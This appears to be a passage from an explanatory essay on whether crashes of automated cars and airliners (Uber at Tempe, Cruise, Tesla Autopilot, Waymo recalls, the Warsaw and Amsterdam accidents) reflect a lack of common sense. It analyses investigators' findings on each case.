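The third condition is less clear. Recognising pedestrians was part of the system's task, so failing to recognise one who was pushing a bicycle is an ordinary error. The software's list of pedestrian goals did not include crossing away from a crosswalk, but Uber knew that people do it. Uber trained its operators with dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. The software lacked a piece of everyday knowledge, but the situation was common and Uber could have prepared for it, so the Tempe crash is weak evidence about the long tail of rare situations.

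The NTSB blamed the operator first. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console where she had put it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. Four days later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have covered in almost ten seconds at the speed of the crash. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but even half that distance would have given an operator enough time to react. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it.

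Investigators also blamed Uber's management. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It rarely checked the videos that showed what its operators were doing, although it had good evidence that they stopped paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy.

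Uber had also removed a safety margin by having the Volvo's built-in emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be too favourable, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at roughly the 43 mph limit of its pedestrian braking. But they do show that a braking system can provide a useful margin without any model of why a pedestrian is crossing, since in most runs slowing the car gave Herzberg time to walk clear.

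On this evidence, inadequate supervision and safety margins explain her death better than the car's lack of everyday knowledge does, though that lack helps explain why the car needed a human to intervene. The board recommended safety plans, a proper permit process and checks on operators, but did not call for a car with better judgement. The NTSB's chairman also told the Senate that automation could reduce crashes significantly.

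The software involved in the crash went out of use long ago. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars carried two people, drove no faster than 25 mph and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The new software no longer paused before braking, kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and included crossing the road among a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, it started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Keeping the tracking history is the broader fix because it helps with any object the software misidentifies, not just pedestrians who cross unexpectedly. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

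### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, Smart Cities Dive reports, and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) then notified California's utilities regulator that the law firm's report was public. Retellings of the report deserve caution, because Luu, who published detailed notes on it, suspected that four of five news stories about it were written by people who had not read it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2024), pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and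 that its published analysis was heavily redacted.

Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent found behind the second movement. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Cruise said the car had inferred a side impact when the impact was frontal. The car tried to leave the traffic lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying where it was.

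Pulling over is a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition after most minor collisions, and Cruise had faced complaints about stranded cars since 2022. But the rule depended on the assumption that nobody would be under the car after a side collision. The software wrongly labelled this crash a side collision, and its model of the scene did not include a person under the car. It therefore continued the manoeuvre and injured the person further.

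Exponent reported that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera until the car came to its final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. The first condition is therefore met, though the view was partial. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating, which meets the second condition. A driver who has just hit someone and can no longer see her knows that she may be under the car.

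The rival explanation, that a sensor error made the car take the wrong step in a sound procedure, accounts only for how the sequence began. Identifying a collision was part of the system's task, and a correct answer would apparently have kept the car still. But the error doesn't explain why nothing stopped the car from moving while it was uncertain what it had hit. The pull-over rule made no use of the fact that people do not disappear after an impact. This makes the dragging a better example of a common-sense failure than Tempe, although the redactions make it hard to be sure what else the software registered.

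A much simpler rule could have prevented the dragging. It would keep the car still after any collision that might involve a person until someone had checked, though it would also block lanes more often. Remote assistance might have provided the check, but according to Fortune (2024), the car had already mislabelled the collision and begun to pull over, and the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote staff saw. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated their software to keep them stationary after a similar crash, a fix that, like the one after Tempe, did not require the car to understand what had happened.

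California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff. General Motors, Cruise's main owner, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

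### Lorries and fire engines in front of Teslas

Tesla's Autopilot only assists the driver. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph without slowing down, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer at Delray Beach, also in Florida, killing its driver, Jeremy Banner.

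Tesla said that in the Williston crash, neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Elon Musk, its chief executive, added that the radar software ignored objects that looked like overhead signs to avoid braking for false alarms. NHTSA concluded in January 2017 that emergency braking systems of that period were designed mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, not collisions with crossing traffic. Tesla told the NTSB that in the Delray Beach crash, Autopilot's vision system did not consistently detect and track the lorry.

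In January 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot was following a vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California. The vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. With the lane apparently clear, the Tesla sped up towards the speed its driver had set and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. Nobody was injured. A person would have wondered why the vehicle ahead had moved over and recognised a fire engine with flashing lights as a reason to slow down.

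These crashes easily meet the second condition. The first is harder to judge, because a camera may struggle to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and Tesla controls most of the evidence about what its software detected. The Williston crash meets the third, because the braking system was not designed to handle crossing traffic. But the designers already knew about crossing traffic, as they knew about jaywalkers, and had relied on the driver to deal with it.

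The NTSB blamed both Florida crashes, in Williston and Delray Beach, mainly on the lorry driver for failing to give way, the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation, and Tesla for a design that let drivers stop paying attention. After Williston, it recommended that carmakers prevent such systems from operating outside the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot on highways without cross-traffic, but the software still let them switch it on elsewhere. After Delray Beach, the NTSB listed the lack of such a restriction among the causes. A restriction would have kept Autopilot off both roads, even if the system had been no better at recognising lorries.

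NHTSA began a defect investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. When it expanded the investigation in June 2022, it reported that in the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

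These figures strongly suggest that drivers were not paying attention. They don't show that the cars' perception was adequate, since drivers needed to intervene only because the car was about to hit something. NHTSA treated the combination of driver inattention and the system's limits as the defect. It found a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger reminders to watch the road. After further crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked.

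### The Tesla investigations in late 2026

Federal investigators have since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla product that also requires a supervising driver. In October 2024, NHTSA started investigating about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened a second investigation, covering 2.88 million cars. According to a Xinhua report carried in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA also planned to examine how the software behaves at railway crossings. The second investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, in which the agency decides whether there may be a defect serious enough for a recall.

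Running an ordinary red light is not a failure of common sense in the sense used here, because obeying signals is a central part of the task. Poor visibility is a more interesting case because, even when glare or fog hides an object, the system may have enough information to tell that it cannot see far. People know to slow down when they cannot see far, and an engineer can also specify this as a margin by limiting the car's speed so that it can stop within the distance it can see.

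*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three more deadly US crashes in which federal filings listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. "Engaged" does not mean that the system caused the crash, and redactions in the filings limit what the public can learn about the crashes.

NHTSA's investigation of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat driverless taxi, concerns the car's certification rather than a crash. The agency opened it on 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began in Austin, Texas (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA wants to know how Tesla concluded that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, some of which Tesla may have treated as inapplicable. A carmaker can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 non-compliant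 vehicles a year. Outlook Business reports in *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* that Tesla had not applied for one, and that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety saw no reasonable interpretation under which the car could comply.

The answer will not show whether the software can drive safely. But a Cybercab on a driverless trip has no human driver, as Brown's and Banner's cars did, so Tesla can no longer attribute a crash to a driver who failed to supervise. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a separate complaint, a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed near schools. When the agency opened that file on 9 October, it listed no crashes and had not decided whether to grant the petition.

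UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), which relays reporting by Electrek, lists four Cybercab crashes on driverless trips and four in testing with a driver present. The driverless crashes were minor. The Cybercab was not at fault in two, crossed a kerb and a pavement at up to 3 mph in another, and drove into a large, water-filled pothole at up to 5 mph in the last. The pothole crash might be a small failure of common sense, since people are wary of puddles whose depth they cannot judge. The testing crashes were more serious: one happened at 53 mph, and two caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four testing crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot apply any of the three conditions to them.

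## What do driverless taxis still get wrong in 2025 and 2026?

Cruise has closed its taxi business and Tesla discloses little about its driverless trips, so most of the recent evidence comes from Waymo. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) counts 15 metropolitan areas where Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Unlike the Uber and Tesla cars, these taxis have no inattentive supervisor to share the blame for mistakes.

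Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five safety recalls with NHTSA. Such a recall rarely takes cars off the road. The company reports a defect and how it is fixing it, normally with new software for every car. Most of what is known about the causes comes from Waymo's own reports. The two latest recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

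| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Complete in November 2025, but NHTSA is reviewing it after further incidents |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater on faster roads without stopping | Limits on where and when the cars run; permanent fix still in development in May |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones at speed | Complete in June, but cars entered closed lanes again from October |
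| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips until Waymo has a software fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off without a traffic officer's permission | Complete on 6 November, too recently to judge |

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in all 50 US states must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around one while children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the taxi came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near the children, and drove away past the stop arm on the far side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

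In 2025, some Waymo taxis waiting for a school bus drove on when they should have stayed put. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was holding the bus up, and moved the car out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it sent the whole fleet a correction so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying put.

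On that account, the third condition for a failure of common sense is hard to meet. The software recognised the bus and had a rule to stop for it, so the knowledge was inside its task until an update interfered with the rule. Koopman, Kane and Black had warned that a software change can introduce a new fault. Still, a person would not need a ranking of rules to see that a bus letting children off is not waiting for a taxi to move.

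Waymo believed its software update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after the update (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district described a car that passed a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

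A later case, the Austin incident of 12 January 2026 that Koopman described, had a different cause. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that this was not a school bus with active signals. The NTSB counted five other vehicles that passed the same bus, two more than Koopman did. Stopping and requesting help was a sensible response, though the request suggests that the software could not confidently identify something most adults would recognise at once.

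On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying it acted because "a majority of incidents" came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. The agency wants to know what caused those incidents, and the January case suggests there may be more than one cause.

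The published counts are out of date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives 19 documented violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* put Austin's count at 20 by 5 December 2025, and the district reported at least two more in January. Waymo had linked a dozen citations to the fault before the fix was complete, so if most incidents really came after the fix, the full number must be much higher.

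Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations may well reflect real progress, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. A car is cited only if someone catches the violation, and the first case that Waymo later traced to the fault did not lead to a citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

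### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the car detected water it might not be able to cross but kept driving at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

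Waymo described the general defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on "higher speed roadways", but did not explain why the speed of the road mattered. The designers may have made the software less likely to stop on fast roads because stopping there risks a collision from behind. That would make sense for a large puddle, but deep water can carry off even a car that enters it slowly.

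The flood is a better example of missing common sense than the school buses because the software had the information it needed and had even flagged the danger. Most adults know what a flood can do to a car, although some still drive into one. Waymo had given the software a response to water, so floods were not wholly outside its task, but the software treated this one as something to cross carefully.

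On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather limits to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This first remedy did not involve teaching the cars anything about water, and it depended on knowing in advance where the water would be. The April limits were evidently not enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to amend its report with a description of the permanent remedy, which was still in development.

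### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway trips to passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. The first recorded problems with roadworks came in April 2026, and Waymo described the incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix, and five did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure into lanes where construction was under way.

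Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a driverless taxi through a Bay Area work zone that month. He told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo said that in the Bay Area entries, its software may have failed to recognise the work zone, put avoiding another freeway hazard ahead of staying out of the closed lane, or both. Failing to recognise a work zone is an ordinary perception error, but the wrong priority resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software put the less important of two reasonable aims first.

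The June recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo improved how its software recognizes work zones, gave them higher priority, and made the cars slow down whenever the software detects that they may be in one. That last change is a narrow version of the habit Koopman described of slowing down when something looks odd. Waymo also began to identify planned closures better in advance and gave remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered one. Waymo says it started returning to freeways on 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July.

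The fix did not last. Waymo recorded eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Waymo tightened the conditions for freeway driving to keep its cars away from closures. On 9 November, three more cars drove through sections that road crews had marked off with cones, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports.

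Waymo said none of these 11 entries caused a collision or an injury. But on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were at work, and noted that the latest incidents had come after corrective action in May. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

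The ban remains in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. Waymo filed its new freeway recall on 19 November and was still developing the remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Its taxis still run on surface streets, where they provide more than half a million trips a week.

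### The police traffic break

The other incident behind California's ban tests common sense much more directly. On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. AutoSpies adds that the car briefly used the shoulder.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes the traffic break, in which one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, which gives crews time to remove debris or clear a crash. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he moved to California. The first time he encountered one, he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving across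 the road with the lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

Hogan's reaction fits the definition of common sense almost exactly. He had no rule for traffic breaks but acted sensibly by using what he knew about police officers. The Waymo car apparently treated the patrol cars as slow traffic. Waymo has not explained what the software registered, so the first condition is probably, but not certainly, met. The developers may have prepared the software for traffic breaks, in which case it failed to recognise this one.

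Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anything, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions. He sees a danger to workers or police who may be standing on a road they believe is closed. A crew that steps out to pick up a ladder relies on every driver behind the patrol car to understand why it is there. If a driverless taxi didn't understand, its collision avoidance would be the crew's only protection.

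### A signal from an officer who is out of sight

Waymo's second recall of 19 November, which concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

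Waymo found that its software sometimes stopped following an officer's instruction once the officer was temporarily hidden, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo linked only one crash to the fault. It is probably the Austin crash in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's mandatory report to the government. In that crash, an officer had directed the other driver into the junction. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, nobody reported an injury, and both cars had to be towed.

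All three conditions fit this crash reasonably well. The software had correctly read the signal a short time earlier, so it would have had the information if it had kept it. Any adult knows that "stop" still applies when a lorry passes in front of the person who said it. Obeying officers was part of the task, but it seems nobody had specified how long an order lasts. The Cruise dragging in San Francisco was similar in that the software's model of the scene no longer included a woman who was still there.

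An engineer can correct much of this by making the car remember the stop order until the officer waves it on. But officers sometimes leave without waving anybody on, and a car that waited for permission would then be stuck like the one at Brachman and Levesque's broken traffic light. Determining that the officer has gone takes a little more knowledge than remembering the order, and a wrong guess can cause the original crash again.

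Waymo sent out the new software between mid-September and 6 November. No later crash of this kind is known, but only one was recorded before the update, so a few weeks without another is very little evidence that the software fixed the problem.

Driverless cars can also hinder emergency crews without disobeying an instruction. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). By then, the city had received complaints about 172 incidents of all kinds involving Waymo's cars since July 2024.

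### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV towards the school, suffered minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Waymo argues that the car reacted faster than a person could have. The company said in a public statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If Waymo's model of the human driver is sound, the automation probably spared the child a worse injury.

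That comparison seems to start both drivers at the same speed, so it tests their reactions and leaves out the choice of speed beforehand. A careful adult who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might already have been driving more slowly. Waymo's own figures indicate how much slower would have been enough. For a car that brakes at a constant rate:

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

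With a starting speed of 17 mph and an impact speed of 6 mph, the last term is 17² − 6², or 253. A car that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the child if it had started below √253, or about 16 mph. This threshold is approximate because the figures are rounded and come from Waymo. Still, driving one or two miles an hour slower would probably have prevented the collision, given the computer's quick reaction. A human driver would have had to be driving slower still to stop in time.

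Waymo's claim and the criticism of its speed can therefore both be right. The car responded very well once it could see the child, but it may have been going too fast for a street where children could be out of sight. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash to determine whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school, and planned to examine speed limits and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB has also opened an inquiry, and neither agency has yet published a finding that settles the question.

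The case is weaker evidence about common sense than the speed calculation might suggest, because engineers could use a map and a clock to make the car slow down near the school at drop-off time. A person who saw double-parked cars and a crossing guard would be just as careful outside a dance class or a birthday party that appears on no map. Raichelgauz's proposed test with the parked truck would measure this ability.

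A petition makes a related allegation about Tesla's driverless taxis, that they speed near schools. A Cybercab also drove into a flooded pothole, which resembles the San Antonio case on a very small scale. Tesla has disclosed too little to show whether its cars have the same weaknesses as Waymo's.

### Seeing the object and missing its meaning

In most of these cases, the car detected what mattered. It stopped for the school bus, slowed for the water or obeyed the officer's first signal, but then acted as if the bus driver wanted it to move, the water were shallow or the order had lapsed. Better cameras would not have helped much. In the Phoenix entries, however, the cars failed to recognise the ramp-closure signs.

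Waymo's reports suggest a more specific weakness: its cars can wrongly rank aims that are each sensible on their own, such as keeping out of a bus's way or avoiding hazards on a freeway. People can usually tell which aim should take priority because they know what each is for. Waymo's engineers have to set the order in advance, and they have corrected it for school buses and work zones after the cars got it wrong. It is unclear whether they can find the remaining bad rankings before the cars act on them.

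Very few of these failures involve rare situations. School buses run every weekday of term, and roadworks are common. The failures are therefore better evidence about Koopman's simplifying assumption that developers fix each kind of problem perfectly the first time than about how many rare situations exist. New work-zone incursions followed each of Waymo's changes: those it made after the Phoenix entries, its June software, and its narrower limits of 6 November. The later incursions may still have been rarer per closure encountered, but Waymo's June report doesn't count the closures its cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from it.

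The incidents also came in clusters. Five cars entered Phoenix work zones on one day, seven entered Bay Area lanes on another, and in November two groups of three did the same. This is a mild version of the shared failure that Koopman, Kane and Black feared in a fleet running identical software. Waymo's first recall also involved a shared failure. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other (Cuthbertson, 2024, *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall*). A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software in both cars wrongly predicted where the pickup would go.

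Even so, the child in Santa Monica is the only person reported injured in any of these incidents. Luck probably played a part, but so did the cars' design. Waymo pointed out in its school-bus report that the systems that detect and avoid pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past the buses. A car that has misunderstood a scene can still brake for a person it detects, so many misunderstandings are harmless. This protection is weakest where someone may appear from behind an obstacle at close range. The law on school buses exists because of this danger, and the child in Santa Monica was hit in this way even though the car's sensors were working.

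## What happens in an aircraft when the automation's assumptions are false?

Airliners had accidents of this kind long before driverless taxis did, and with much simpler software. Engineers wrote the software's conditions and formulas by hand instead of training it on examples, and it responds to the same inputs in the same way on every flight. This makes it the purest example of a controller that only applies rules. Investigators can also identify a false assumption exactly by comparing a written condition with the flight recorder data second by second.

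Investigators have published detailed findings on four cases, the last of which is a pair of crashes. Each case has two competing explanations. One is that the program could not check whether a reading made sense. The other is that its designers neglected an established engineering rule, for example that no single failed part should be able to cause a disaster, that sensors should be checked against one another, or that a hazard's rating should match the harm it can do.

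### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. The captain in command and one passenger died.

An airliner has three ways of slowing down after it lands. Ground spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, rise to destroy the lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could bring the aircraft down, so the A320's software locked both until it registered a landing. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation, gives the conditions:

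- The spoilers needed a load of at least 6,300 kg on the shock absorber of each main landing gear leg, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both legs.
- The reversers needed the load on both legs, whatever the wheel speed.

The two legs together therefore had to carry 12,600 kg, about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9 tonnes. If the wings still carried more than four-fifths of the weight, the reversers stayed locked even while the aircraft rolled along the runway. The crew could not override this.

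Aircraft ahead had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual advised. The tower had told them the wind was coming from ahead and to the right, so they banked slightly right to counter it. But by then the wind had moved behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10.

The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the nose wheels followed three seconds later. But the extra speed kept so much lift on the wings that the left landing gear did not compress until nine seconds after the first contact, 1,525 metres along. In that time, the pilot flying pressed the brakes, found that they did not work and asked the other pilot to help.

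The spoilers were fully up two seconds after the left leg compressed, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The wheel brakes began to work after about four seconds. The Polish report is inconsistent about whether the brakes also depended on the 72-knot condition. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

Once the devices were working, the aircraft slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared. As a rough estimate, braking at that rate from first contact, at a ground speed of 170 knots, would have stopped it about 200 metres before the end of the runway. This suggests that the aircraft would not have overrun the runway without the delay.

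As at Thule, no part had failed. The left leg really was carrying too little weight. The false assumption was that an aircraft on a runway rests firmly on both main legs, or at least spins the wheels on both. The flight recorder shows that for six of the nine seconds the right leg was compressed, the nose wheels were down and the height was two feet or less. For most of that time the pilots were demanding full reverse thrust. Anyone given this description would say that the aircraft had landed, so Warsaw fits the three conditions for a failure of common sense quite well.

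The logic was also close to circular, because spoilers put weight on the wheels, and the program required weight on the wheels before it released the spoilers. Meeting the wheel-speed condition would also have released them, but the left wheels were evidently not turning fast enough. The Main Commission thought the tyres were probably sliding on a film of water from the beginning.

It nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design as an influence on their actions. The pilots could still have broken off the landing. Their own displays showed the tailwind that the tower's report had missed, so two people with common sense had also overlooked a contradiction.

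The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency control that would let pilots use the spoilers and reversers regardless of what the software registered. It also asked for better figures in the manual, which had an instruction to add speed in windshear but no method for calculating the extra runway needed.

### Amsterdam, 2009

A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The Boeing 737-800 has two. As Turkish Airlines flight 1951 approached Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, its left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet when the aircraft was at 1,950 feet, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*.

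The autothrottle, which sets engine power, took its height from the left altimeter. *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (Dutch Safety Board, 2010) explains that the autothrottle would switch to the right altimeter only if the left system detected an error in itself, and the left system classed −8 feet as valid. An airliner's engines should be idling just before touchdown, so the autothrottle had a mode that cut the power below 27 feet once the flaps were far enough out. The flaps were far enough out and the left altimeter's reading was below 27 feet, so the autothrottle cut the power.

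The autopilot, meanwhile, was using the right-hand altimeter, whose reading was correct, so two parts of the same automation were using heights almost 2,000 feet apart. The autopilot kept following the descent path to the runway, and with the engines idling it could do that only by raising the nose further as the speed fell.

The pilots had several chances to notice. The word RETARD on their displays indicated that the autothrottle had closed the throttles. At 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected, and at 126 knots the frame of the speed display began to flash. The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of an approaching stall, went off at 460 feet. Descending from 750 feet to 460 on a normal path takes roughly 25 seconds.

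The first officer pushed the throttles forward at once. Then the captain took over the controls, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back. The pilots selected full power nine seconds after the stall warning. By then the wings had stalled and the aircraft had only about 350 feet in which to recover. It crashed in a field 1.5 km short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

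Boeing could not have caught this fault simply by programming the autothrottle to reject negative heights, because slightly negative values are normal on the ground. The radio height recorded at Warsaw was −2 feet several times as the A320 rolled along the runway. At Amsterdam, −8 feet was absurd because the other altimeter and nearly everything else on the flight deck contradicted it. A passenger told that one instrument put the aircraft below the runway and another put it at 1,950 feet would have known that something was wrong. The accident clearly meets the three conditions if the "system" is the aircraft's automation as a whole, although the autothrottle on its own did not use the second reading.

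Boeing already knew about part of the danger. Since 2004, its guide for preparing an aircraft for departure had warned that if a radio altimeter was out of order, pilots must not use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. The pilots' in-flight manuals had no equivalent warning. When the Dutch Safety Board asked why, Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a recognisable warning, which this fault had not produced, and that a back-up system takes over when the first one fails. The second point was the false assumption behind the accident, because the back-up took over only when the first system detected its own fault.

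Albright, a pilot who wrote a case study of the crash, says radio altimeters were the most common maintenance complaint at Turkish Airlines. He says Boeing knew a bad one could idle the engines in flight but thought the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert the crew. A bad altimeter had idled the same aircraft's engines on two earlier flights.
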